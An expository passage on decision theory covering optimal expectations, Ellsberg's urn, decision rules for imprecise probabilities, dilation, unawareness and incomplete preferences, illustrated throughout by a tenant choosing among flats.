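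In the simplest case there are two periods and one uncertain event, such as a promotion. Its true probability is $p$, and the person believes that it is $q$. She takes the action $a_q$ that is best given her belief, looks forward to the result in the first period, and lives with it in the second. Her average well-being is

$$W(q)=\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_q[u(a_q)]+\mathbb{E}_p[u(a_q)]\Big)$$

The first term is what she expects, and the second is what she will get on average. Suppose her belief starts out accurate and becomes slightly more optimistic. The first term rises in proportion to the change, because she now gives more weight to the better outcome. The second hardly falls, because her action was the best one for the true probability, and when payoffs vary smoothly with the action, a small departure from the best one loses very little. The gain from slight optimism is therefore first-order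 and the loss second-order, so perfectly accurate beliefs are not the best ones to have.

For illustration, say that each percentage point of excess hope adds 0.1 to the tenant's pleasure while she waits to hear about the promotion. It also leads her to spend too much on furniture, which costs her 0.005 times the square of the number of points:

| Excess optimism (percentage points) | Added pleasure | Cost of worse decisions | Net gain |
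|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 30 | 3.00 | 4.50 | −1.50 |

She does best if she overrates her chances by ten points. Brunnermeier and Parker used the model to explain why people save too little when they are young and hold too few different investments.

The argument about small steps applies only when actions adjust smoothly. When they don't, outright delusion can be optimal in the model. With accurate beliefs and an even chance that the tram will run, the tenant takes the near flat, expects 60 and gets 60. If she convinces herself that the tram is certain to run, she takes the far flat, looks forward to 100 and gets 50 on average, so her well-being is 75. By the same calculation, she is better off being certain of the tram whenever its true chance of running is above 20 per cent.

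Philosophers have long doubted that anyone can choose a belief in this way. Bernard Williams argued in 1970 that a person who knew she could acquire beliefs at will, whether or not they were true, could not regard them as beliefs about how things are. A defender can answer that the model describes the outcome of a process nobody carries out deliberately. The tenant can dwell on encouraging remarks from her manager and avoid colleagues who know better. This could make her somewhat optimistic, but it gives no reason to expect the exact amount of optimism that maximises her well-being. Evolution favours offspring over happiness, so it does not obviously provide a reason either.

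Another difficulty is that if the tenant knows she has raised her estimate of her chances by ten points for comfort, she can subtract them again and lose the comfort. The model works only if her beliefs respond to how much her mistakes would harm her while she takes those beliefs to be accurate. This is possible if one part of her mind adjusts the beliefs and another accepts them, but then it is hard to say that she has chosen her beliefs or that she is rational to hold them.

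If people do balance comfort against the cost of mistakes when forming beliefs, they should be less optimistic when that cost is higher. In the table above, doubling it would halve the best amount of optimism. Guy Mayraz tested this in an experiment reported in 2011. Participants predicted wheat prices from charts and received a bonus for accuracy, but some also stood to gain from a high price and others from a low one. Those who wanted a high price predicted higher prices, and a larger bonus did not reduce the difference. Jan Engelmann and colleagues found something similar in 2024, when they warned participants that certain visual patterns might bring an electric shock. Participants were worse at recognising those patterns, and paying them more for accuracy did not significantly help. These experiments are good evidence that people think wishfully, but they give little support to the model's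 prediction that people do so less when mistakes cost more. The stakes were small, however, and people may be more careful about a house or a career.

Ran Spiegler pointed out in 2008 that choices in the model also depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose the tram has a 30 per cent chance of running. With two flats on offer, the tenant does best to be certain that it will run and take the far flat, for a well-being of 65. Now add a third flat, worth 120 if the tram runs and −100 if it doesn't. If she were more than 83 per cent sure of the tram, she would take the third flat, and her well-being would be at most 43. To choose the far flat, she would have to be less sure than that, and her well-being would be at most about 57. So she gives up her false belief about the tram and takes the near flat, for 60. Adding an option she rejects has reversed her choice between the other two, which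 cannot happen under expected utility theory.

Spiegler also argued that the original model cannot explain why people avoid information. In that model, a person never loses by receiving a free signal, because she can choose to believe that it means nothing. Yet few people at risk of Huntington's disease take the genetic test, although it is cheap and reliable. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey found in 2013 that untested people were too optimistic about their health, and made decisions such as when to retire as if they did not have the disease. They thought optimal expectations explained this well, assuming that a person who has seen her result can no longer deceive herself about it.

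## Choosing when probabilities or possibilities are missing

The child of a parent with Huntington's disease has a one-in-two chance of having inherited it. Decision theorists call her situation risk, because she knows the odds. A tenant who wonders whether her landlord will sell the building knows less. From the rumours she has heard, she would put the chance between 20 and 60 per cent, but she has no reason to settle on any number within that range. This is ambiguity, or uncertainty without a single probability. A month ago, she was in a state of unawareness: it had never occurred to her that a landlord could sell a building with tenants in it, so she had no opinion about how likely a sale was.

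Thinking longer would let her work out a digit of π, but not a precise probability of a sale. Weirich points out in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection cannot make up for missing information. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why anyone, even with a fast computer, should be 54 per cent sure that the next object will be toothpaste, rather than 18 or 91 per cent. Elga still argues that a perfectly rational agent would have a precise probability.

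### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known evidence that people treat ambiguity differently from risk comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and these bets pay the following amounts in dollars:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| On black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
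| On red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| On black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. In each case they choose the bet whose number of winning balls they know. No probabilities $r$, $b$ and $y$ for the three colours fit both choices, because the first implies $r>b$, while the second implies $b+y>r+y$, and so $b>r$.

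The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which implies that a payment that is the same whichever bet is chosen should not reverse anyone's preference. The bets on red and black both pay nothing if a yellow ball is drawn, and adding 100 dollars to both for yellow turns them into the other two bets. People who violate independence in Allais's lottery know all the probabilities, whereas here the violation seems to come from not knowing them.

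Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, held that such choices are deliberate and orderly, and that many reasonable people do not wish to change them. Savage broke his own axioms when Ellsberg tested him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports a suggestion by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that people are reacting to a suspected trick rather than to ambiguity, because they are used to bets in which the other side has an advantage. This could explain how people treat a real bookmaker, but it is a less convincing explanation of the choices of decision theorists who know that the urn is imaginary. Some experiments have also found the pattern to be rarer than its fame suggests.

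### Four rules for a set of probabilities

An imprecise probability represents a state of belief with a set of probability functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. For the urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for black range from 0 to 2/3.

When evidence arrives, the tenant updates each member of the set in the usual way. Suppose she sees a surveyor in the hallway, which is twice as likely if the landlord is going to sell as if not. Her range for a sale then moves from 0.2–0.6 to about 0.33–0.75. If her range had been 0 to 1, it would stay 0 to 1 after any number of such sightings. Critics call this belief inertia. Susanna Rinard replies that it is never reasonable to be in such a state of total ignorance. That seems right in this case, because the tenant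 knows something about landlords from the start.

If all the probability functions in the set $\mathcal{P}$ agree on the best option, the agent should take it. Theorists have proposed several rules for cases where the functions disagree. Let $E_p(a)$ be the expected utility of option $a$ according to the function $p$.

- Maximin expected utility, for which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied axioms in 1989, selects the option whose lowest expected utility, $\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}E_p(a)$, is highest.
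- E-admissibility, Isaac Levi's rule, allows an option if at least one member ranks it best, so that for some $p$ in $\mathcal{P}$, $E_p(a)\ge E_p(b)$ for every option $b$.
- Maximality, Peter Walley's rule, excludes an option $a$ only if there is a single rival $b$ that every member prefers, so that $E_p(b)>E_p(a)$ for every $p$ in $\mathcal{P}$.
- Minimax regret looks at how far an option could fall short of the best one. It selects the option with the smallest value of $\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\big(\max_b E_p(b)-E_p(a)\big)$.

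Suppose the tenant has three options. Option A is a furnished room elsewhere, worth 0.45 to her whether or not the landlord sells the building. Option B is a long lease in the building, worth 1 if he doesn't sell and 0 if he does. Option C is a place on a developer's waiting list, worth 1 if he sells and 0 if he doesn't. If $p$ is the probability of a sale, the expected utility is $1-p$ for B and $p$ for C.

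| Option | Expected utility at p = 0.2 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.6 | Lowest expected utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Maximin picks A, because it guarantees 0.45. Minimax regret picks B, which never falls more than 0.2 short of the best option. E-admissibility allows B and C but not A, because whatever the chance of a sale, either B or C is worth at least 0.5. Maximality allows all three, because neither B nor C beats A at every chance of a sale. B does not beat A if a sale is likely, and C does not if a sale is unlikely.

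One argument against A is that the tenant could toss a coin between B and C. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever the chance of a sale, so every member of the committee prefers it to A. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, uses a similar case to argue that an option like A should perhaps not count as optimal. If the tenant may choose at random, maximality also excludes A, and in general the two rules then agree. Even a maximin agent prefers the toss, because it guarantees an expected utility of 0.5. But once the coin has landed, she holds either B or C, and by her rule A is better than either, so the toss helps her only if she abides by the result.

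Maximin also makes her choice depend on the upper end of her range, the number she can least defend. If she thought the chance of a sale was at most 54 per cent, B would guarantee 0.46 and she would choose B, but if she thought it was at most 56 per cent, B would guarantee only 0.44 and she would choose the furnished room.

A different weakness of minimax regret is that the tenant's choice can depend on options she rejects. Suppose she could also make a speculative investment worth 2 if the landlord sells and −1 if he doesn't. Its expected value at $p=0.6$ is 0.8, which raises B's largest regret to 0.4. A's remains 0.35, so she switches from B to A, although she would never make the investment.

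E-admissibility and maximality avoid these faults partly by leaving more options open. They narrow the choice as the agent's beliefs become more precise, but the tenant must still choose between B and C in some other way. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives a set of conditions on choice that exactly characterises each rule, so neither is an arbitrary compromise.

Of the four rules, only maximin ranks the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn strictly above the alternatives. Betting on red guarantees a one-in-three chance of winning, while betting on black guarantees no chance. Betting on black or yellow guarantees a two-in-three chance, while betting on red or yellow guarantees only one in three. Minimax regret ranks the two bets equally in both cases, and the other two rules allow either bet. The usual choices are therefore some evidence that people are cautious about ambiguity,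 but they do not show that people should be.

### When learning makes belief less precise

Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility assumes a single probability function. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show what can happen without one. In their example, urns X and Y each hold ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how many of each colour are in each urn. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will be drawn from. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

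The chance of black is exactly one half however the marbles are distributed, so the bet has an expected utility of 1. Now suppose the agent can first learn, for free, which urn the coin has selected. If it is X, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because X might hold no black marbles or only black ones. The same is true of Y, so whichever urn she learns about, her probability for black widens from exactly one half to the full range from 0 to 1. This widening is called dilation, and *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates the conditions under which it occurs.

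The philosopher Roger White objected to dilation in a similar case with a painted coin. He argued that it is odd for someone to have a definite opinion today if she knows she will have none tomorrow, whatever she learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the range of probabilities leaves out part of her state of mind. A committee member who thinks all the black marbles are in X becomes certain of black on hearing "X" and certain of white on hearing "Y". A member who thinks they are all in Y does the reverse. The range is the same whether they hear "X" or "Y", but each member learns something different.

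This reply makes dilation less mysterious, but it does not solve the practical problem. Once the agent hears which urn it is, the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3, so a maximin agent refuses it and gets 0. If she isn't told, she takes the bet, which has an expected value of 1. Because she can foresee this, she would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid being told.

Bradley and Steele regard paying to avoid free evidence as irrational, and prefer maximality because it never requires such a payment. It does permit one, however. The member who thinks that all the black marbles are in X would, if she alone controlled the later choice, bet on hearing "X" and decline on hearing "Y", for an average of 1.5. But the committee will disagree after hearing the evidence, and either choice will be permissible. At worst it will decline on "X" and bet on "Y", for an average of −0.5. She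 therefore can't say whether learning is better or worse than paying a small fee for ignorance. Bradley and Steele add that no other rule does better with free evidence. That may be the best available result for imprecise belief, but it still permits a choice that they consider irrational.

Defenders have also questioned whether dilation is a fault unique to sets of probabilities. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that a much broader class of theories allows people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), whether dilation is a fault depends on what the set is for. Dilation is troubling if the set describes what someone can infer from her evidence, but the final test of an inference is the action it recommends, and the maximin agent does badly with the marbles by that test.

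### Turning down a sure gain

Elga argued for precise probabilities using two bets on a proposition such as rain tomorrow. The dry bet wins 15 dollars if it stays dry and loses 10 if it rains. The rain bet wins 15 if it rains and loses 10 if it stays dry. A person knows in advance that she will be offered both bets, one right after the other, with no news about the weather in between. Taking both earns her 5 dollars for certain, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

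Nobody who maximises expected utility with a single probability for rain would refuse both bets. She would refuse the dry bet only if she thought the chance of rain was at least 60 per cent, and the rain bet only if she thought it was at most 40 per cent. But suppose her probabilities for rain range from 10 to 80 per cent. The expected value of the dry bet then ranges from −5 to 12.50 dollars, and that of the rain bet from −7.50 to 10 dollars. If she considers each offer separately, E-admissibility and maximality allow her to refuse both.

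Elga argued that every way of repairing this fails. The bettor could act as if the chance of rain were 45 per cent, the middle of her range. But then she must value a ticket that pays 100 dollars for rain at exactly 45 dollars, and if her evidence can justify a price that precise, it is unclear why it can't justify a precise probability. Her beliefs could instead narrow to fit whatever she has just done, so that refusing the dry bet makes her more confident of rain. But then putting on a raincoat would do the same. Or she could refuse the dry bet and resolve to take the rain bet. But she cares only about money, and when the rain bet is offered, it has the same consequences for her as for someone who had never heard of the dry bet. Elga sees no reason why she should have to accept it when the other person need not.

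He later withdrew part of the argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that a maximin agent who looks ahead will take both bets. She foresees that if she takes the dry bet, she will also take the rain bet, because the pair guarantees 5 dollars. If she refuses the dry bet, she will refuse the rain bet too and end up with nothing, so she takes the dry bet. But this is the same rule that led her to pay to avoid information about the marbles, so that objection still applies.

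Other replies defend more permissive rules. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that a rule may allow someone to refuse both bets. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud 2013) offers a rule that gives the intuitive answer, then constructs a more complex series of choices that is harder for imprecise agents to handle.

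The most natural defence is that the agent should choose a whole plan. Every member of her committee prefers "take both" to "refuse both", so even maximality excludes refusing both if she compares plans. A plan also helps with the marbles. If she decides to bet on black whichever urn she hears about, the plan is worth exactly 1 and the information does no harm. In both cases she loses by reopening the decision halfway through. Elga's point about the second offer is a serious objection to this defence, because by then she has no reason to follow the plan except that she chose it. An agent with a precise probability doesn't need that commitment, which is a real advantage of precision. But an agent without one could get the same advantage, without learning anything more about the weather, by picking any number between 10 and 80 per cent at random.

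### The work of being imprecise

Rules for agents with little information can be harder to run than expected utility. To maximise expected utility over ten options, an agent works out ten weighted sums. With a set of probabilities, she has to find the lowest value that such a sum takes anywhere in the set. This is usually a linear program, the problem of making a weighted sum as small or large as possible within limits that are weighted sums too. With only one unknown chance, the tenant just has to check 0.2 and 0.6. For larger problems, the number of linear programs depends on the rule. The figures for E-admissibility and maximality come from Troffaes, and the others follow from the definitions:

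| Rule | Linear programs for n options | For ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | none | 0 |
| Maximin expected utility | n | 10 |
| E-admissibility | n, each with n extra constraints | 10 |
| Maximality | n² − n | 90 |
| Minimax regret | n² − n | 90 |
| E-admissibility, with choices by lot | up to n! | up to 3,628,800 |

Maximality and minimax regret take more programs because they compare every option with every other. Choosing by lot, which removed the disagreement about the furnished room, can make the calculation infeasible, although the worst case arises only if all the options are E-admissible. Troffaes suggests a first step that takes little computation: the agent works out the highest and lowest expected utility of each option, which takes 20 programs for ten options, and discards any option whose highest value is below another's lowest. The tenant could drop a room worth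 0.4, because A guarantees 0.45.

A sequence of decisions is harder to plan without a precise probability. With one, an agent can start from the last decision, find the best choice there, and work backwards. Under a permissive rule, a later decision may have several acceptable choices, and she has to allow for all of them. Ten later decisions with two acceptable choices each give 1,024 combinations. A bounded agent may therefore do better to pick a reasonable probability and check whether her choice would change at the ends of the probability range.

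### Possibilities missing from the list

All these rules assume that the agent can list what might happen. A month ago, the tenant listed only two possibilities for next year, that her rent would stay the same or that it would rise. She had not thought of a sale, which is different from giving it a very low probability or a probability of zero. Someone who gives a sale a probability of 1 per cent gives "no sale" 99 per cent and would accept good odds on either, but the tenant had no opinion about either. Someone who gives a sale a probability of zero and updates by conditional probabilities can never raise it, but the tenant took a sale seriously as soon as a neighbour mentioned it.

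Walley's work on which events to count as possible comes close to this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he calls an event apparently possible unless the agent has found that it contradicts her information, and pragmatically possible only if she judges it important enough to consider. These definitions suit someone who deliberately leaves meteorites out of her plans, but someone who has never thought of a sale can't judge its importance.

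In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for adjusting probabilities when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the agent excludes some possibilities and raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion. In reverse Bayesianism, the agent gives the new possibility a probability and lowers those of the old ones in proportion, so their ratios stay the same. Suppose the tenant thought that her rent had a 60 per cent chance of staying the same and a 40 per cent chance of rising. If she now gives a sale a 20 per cent chance, the others fall to 48 and 32 per cent, which is still a ratio of three to two. If a new idea only divides an old possibility, as when she realises that a rise could be large or small, she divides the original 40 per cent between the parts.

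The rule does not determine how much probability the sale should get, and keeping the old ratios is not always sensible. The thought of a sale may remind the tenant that her landlord is short of money, which makes a rent rise more likely relative to an unchanged rent. A defender of the rule can treat this as a separate step, in which the tenant should update in the ordinary way after making room for the sale. But if the idea and its implications occur to her together, the two steps are hard to separate.

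An agent can also prepare for possibilities she has not thought of. She can reserve some probability for "something else", perhaps based on how often her past plans have met with surprises. The difficulty is deciding how good or bad the unknown event would be. Suppose a fixed lease is worth 1 if nothing unexpected happens, and a lease she can end early is worth 0.9. Suppose also that after a surprise the fixed lease would be worth 0, while she could leave the flexible one and find something worth 0.6. If $q$ is the probability she reserves, the flexible lease is better when

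$$0.9(1-q)+0.6q>1-q,\qquad\text{that is, when } q>\tfrac17$$

If three of her last ten leases ended for reasons she had not foreseen, she has good reason to choose the flexible one. She has to guess how much flexibility would be worth when the next surprise came, but she doesn't need to know what that surprise would be. Pleasant surprises could make the fixed lease the better choice.

She can also look for what she has missed, for instance by asking former tenants what went wrong or whether there are other kinds of lease. She cannot calculate the value of this information in the usual way, because that requires a list of the possible answers, but she can estimate it roughly from past experience. If one conversation in four has turned up a risk or an option that changed her plans, another is probably worth an afternoon before she signs a two-year lease, but not before she books a room for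 one night.

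## Conflicting values and incomplete preferences

Former tenants can tell someone what is wrong with a building, but not how much rent a shorter commute is worth to her. Suppose the tenant knows all she needs to know about three flats and has scored each from 0 to 1 on rent and on commute. A higher score means a lower rent or a shorter journey. She is sure that rent deserves between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight, but no number in that range strikes her as the right one. If rent gets the weight $w$, a flat with scores $r$ and $c$ is worth $wr+(1-w)c$:

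| Flat | Rent | Commute | Worth at w = 0.3 | At w = 0.5 | At w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Suppose a tenant is choosing between flat X, which has the lower rent, and flat Y, which has the shorter commute. X is better if rent gets more than half the weight, and Y is better if it gets less. An agent's values conflict when they favour different options, and she may have no settled rate for trading one value against another. Her preferences are then incomplete, because for some pairs of options she neither ranks one above the other nor considers them equally good. *Marginal Utility Matters* attributes such cases to goods that provide different benefits rather than different amounts of the same one, and denies that they are a sign of irrationality. A low rent leaves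 the tenant with more money and a short commute leaves her with more time, but she can want more of both without knowing how much of one to give up for the other.

### Why someone may have no preference

A small improvement to X shows that the tenant doesn't find X and Y equally good, even though she prefers neither. Suppose the landlord of X lowers the rent slightly and adds a bicycle shed, which turns it into $X^+$, with scores of 0.82 and 0.32. $X^+$ is better than X at every weight. If X and Y were equally good, $X^+$ would also have to be better than Y, but Y still scores higher than $X^+$ whenever the weight on rent is below 0.475. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives an everyday example. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever gets an eleventh, but an extra dollar may not settle a choice between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost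 wedding album.

The test assumes that anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly which conditions of this kind such arguments need. They add that the result need not be a problem for rational choice. The tenant can still prefer $X^+$ to X and take either $X^+$ or Y.

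She might instead have a complete ranking and not know what it is. Perhaps a month of commuting would teach her that rent deserves a weight of 0.6. Then she can treat the weight like any other unknown quantity. If her best estimate is 0.5, X and Y tie at 0.55, but $X^+$ is worth 0.57 and she should take it over Y. Such a small improvement would not settle the choice if she had no exact weight to discover. In 1997 the economist Amartya Sen drew a related distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, which further thought or information may remove, and "assertive" incompleteness, where the agent holds that the options cannot be ranked.

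Sen thought that an agent in this position may choose any option, as long as she prefers no other to it. His example was Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not rank them, although either was better than starving. Sen's standard allows the tenant to choose X, Y or Z. Isaac Levi set a stricter standard by extending E-admissibility, his rule for imprecise probabilities, to conflicts of value, which excludes Z because no acceptable weighting makes it best.

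The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options like X and Y may be comparable after all, even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Applied to flats, her argument starts with a damp, overpriced flat near the tenant's office that is plainly worse than X. Someone improves it bit by bit until it is as good as Y. It is hard to believe that one small improvement, such as a new tap, could make two comparable flats incomparable. If no such step can, then X and Y are comparable and must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par".

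One reply is that arguments by small steps are unreliable, since a similar argument would prove that nobody can go bald by losing one hair at a time. It may be vague which flat is better. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) describes a similar disagreement about the choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Some philosophers take the example to show that preferences may be incomplete, and others that they may be indeterminate. The range of weights doesn't settle which view is right. It implies an exact point at which the improved flat stops being worse than X, but only because the limits are set at exactly 0.3 and 0.7, and the tenant would be unlikely to defend those figures to three decimal places.

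### Expected utility without completeness

Completeness is one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so the tenant has no utility function in their sense. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) built a parallel theory that doesn't assume it. He doubted that rationality requires people to compare every pair of options. For example, someone may prefer cocoa to a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, and prefer the gamble if those chances are reversed, but be unwilling to name the exact odds at which she would switch.

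In Aumann's theory a utility function represents preferences in one direction only:

$$A\succ B\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbb{E}[u(A)]>\mathbb{E}[u(B)]$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reverse need not hold. With a weight of 0.6 on rent, X is worth 0.60 and Y is worth 0.52, although the tenant does not prefer X. A weight of 0.4 would represent her preferences just as well. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, but that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences. Two are enough for the tenant. Since each flat's worth changes at a constant rate with $w$, a flat that beats another at 0.3 and at 0.7 also beats it at every weight in between.

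A single function cannot show which pairs the tenant is unable to rank. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, therefore use a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions, and require all of them to agree:

$$A\succsim B\quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathbb{E}[u(A)]\ge\mathbb{E}[u(B)]\ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } \mathcal{U}$$

Here $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". Such a set exists if preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable continuity condition. The tenant's set contains one function for each weight from 0.3 to 0.7. Adding or removing weights between the two ends would not change her preferences. Dubra and colleagues proved that the set is unique apart from differences that do not affect preferences.

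If she also lacks a precise probability that the tram will run, she needs a set of pairs, each with a probability function and a utility function. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau found that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms allows some utility functions in the set to make the worth of an outcome depend on the state in which it occurs. He needed a stronger axiom to exclude them.

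When a set of utility functions represents someone's preferences, she can prefer a gamble to an option without preferring any of the gamble's possible results to that option. Suppose the tenant can toss a coin between X and Y. The toss has average scores of 0.6 and 0.5, so it beats Z by 0.05 at every weight, and she must prefer it to Z. But she doesn't prefer X to Z, because Z is better when the weight on rent is below 0.375, and she doesn't prefer Y to Z, because Z is better when that weight is above 0.625.

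*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom against this. If an agent prefers one lottery to another, she must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and the paper recommends giving up independence. A defender of independence can reply that the toss offers better prospects than Z whatever the right weight is. That reply is convincing if there is a right weight that the tenant doesn't know, but less so if she has no such weight and cares only about the flat she ends up in.

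### Good enough on every score

At any weight at all, even 0 or 1, either X or Y is worth more than Z. But if the tenant considers 0.45 good enough on each score, Z is the only flat that passes, because X fails on commute and Y fails on rent. Simon proposed judging options in this way when values have no common denominator, as when someone compares jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. He replaced the single payoff with a vector, a list that has one payoff $V_i$ for each value, and set a separate aspiration level $k_i$ for each:

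$$V_i\ge k_i\quad\text{for every } i$$

He used the same rule for groups, with one payoff for each member, and for uncertain choices, with one payoff for each possible outcome. In all these cases the usual model fails because there is no complete ordering. The rule may leave no acceptable option, or more than one.

In 1962 the economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten published a theory of how an agent might adjust several levels at once, which they called aspiration adaptation. It assumes that the goals are incomparable, so the agent has no rate for exchanging them. She does have an order of urgency and a "retreat variable", the goal on which she gives way first. Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, describe the theory, which in a simple form goes as follows:

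1. Set an aspiration level for each goal.
2. If no option meets all the levels, lower the level of the retreat variable by one step. Repeat until some option passes.
3. Raise the level of the most urgent goal by one step if some option would still pass. If none would, try the next most urgent goal.
4. When no level can go any higher, take an option that passes.

Suppose the tenant moves in steps of 0.05, treats rent as the more urgent goal, and starts by requiring 0.45 on both scores. Z passes. She can raise the rent level to 0.55 but can't raise the commute level, so she takes Z. If she starts at 0.60 for rent and 0.50 for commute, no flat passes. She can then lower the commute level to 0.30, where X passes, or lower the rent level to 0.40, where Y passes. She can therefore end up with any of the three flats, depending on her starting levels and her retreat variable. This is reasonable if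 she chose them to reflect what she cares about, but if she picked them casually, the resulting choice of flat is no better considered.

Rosenfeld and Kraus looked for this kind of reasoning in more than a hundred programs that computer science students wrote for two tasks. In one, the program had to buy a television. Prices averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each further shop cost 15 to visit, so the best rule was to buy at the first price of 789 or less. In the other, the program set price and quality for a simulated monopoly over fifty periods. Although both tasks had an optimal solution, most programs used rules of thumb, many with elements of Selten's theory. Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch, in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, also used a simulated monopoly, and let participants choose which short-term variables to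 control and what targets to set. These tasks can show that people set separate targets when they can't work out the best trade-off, but not how people choose between values that have no common measure, because only money counted.

Selten's theory has recently been used in software that checks what AI agents propose to do on a computer network. Isolating an infected server, for example, improves security but interrupts the service. In *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained on such decisions can only learn an average if it isn't told which goal had priority each time. If security came first in half the cases, the model will give isolating the server and leaving it running a 50 per cent chance each of being right. Their system, Bartleby-1.2, scores every action on every goal without regard to the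 operator's priorities, and then raises, keeps or lowers its aspiration levels. It also has a fixed minimum for each goal, and refuses all the proposed actions if every one of them falls below at least one minimum.

When the researchers reversed the priorities, Bartleby-1.2 responded correctly in 47 of 48 pairs of cases. A version with the priorities written into its prompt did so in 35, and a version with no information about priorities did so in none. When the minimums changed, Bartleby-1.2 was right in only 24 of 48 pairs, and the prompted version in 12. On a separate set of 200 cases, the prompted version did better, scoring 85.5 per cent to Bartleby-1.2's 81.5. Telling a model the priorities therefore matters a great deal, but the evidence that it also needs Selten's procedure is mixed.

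### Weights, priorities and bargains

The most familiar way to settle a conflict between values is to fix a weight for each. With a weight of 0.6 on rent, the tenant chooses X. But she needs a reason for choosing 0.6, and the effect of that weight depends on how she scales the scores. If she spread the commute scores over twice the range, the same weights would make commuting count twice as much. A weighted sum can also never select a balanced flat like Z, whatever the weights, because Z lies below the line joining X and Y on a graph of the two scores.

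A strict order of priority only requires her to know which value comes first. If rent comes first, she takes X. But she would also give up X for a flat that scores 0.81 on rent and 0 on commute, which few people would do. Like take-the-best, a strict order of priority conflicts with the continuity condition.

With thresholds, neither value can completely override the other, but too many or too few options may pass. All three flats pass if the tenant sets both thresholds at 0.3, and none pass at 0.5.

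She could also imagine rent and commute as two people bargaining over the flat. John Nash's solution from 1950 multiplies each side's gains over having no agreement. Suppose that without a new flat she stays in her present one, which scores 0.3 on rent and 0.2 on commute. X gains 0.5 on rent and 0.1 on commute, for a product of 0.05, and Y has the same product. Z gains 0.25 on both, for a product of 0.0625, and wins. This method needs no exchange rate between rent and commute, because doubling every gain in commute would double all the products and leave their order unchanged. But if her present flat scored 0.2 on rent, Y would win instead. Two people can refuse a deal and keep what they have, so that fallback should affect what they agree on. It is harder to see why the tenant's present flat should affect how she ranks two others once she has decided to leave it.

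Real bargaining may not lead to a single answer. *Refining Raiffa* (2019) models price negotiations in which both sides lower their aspirations, and predicts a range of fair prices instead of one. Such a range could leave the tenant with more than one candidate among the three flats.

Apart from strict priority, all these methods use more than the order of the flats on each score. Suppose the tenant wants a complete and transitive ranking that puts one flat above another if it is better on both scores, but in comparing two flats she may consider only which is ahead on rent and which on commute. X and $X^+$ are both ahead of Y on rent and behind it on commute, so if she called X and Y a tie, she would have to call $X^+$ and Y a tie too. X and $X^+$ would then also be tied, although $X^+$ is better on both scores. She therefore cannot call a tie when the scores conflict, and the same score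 must always win, which is strict priority.

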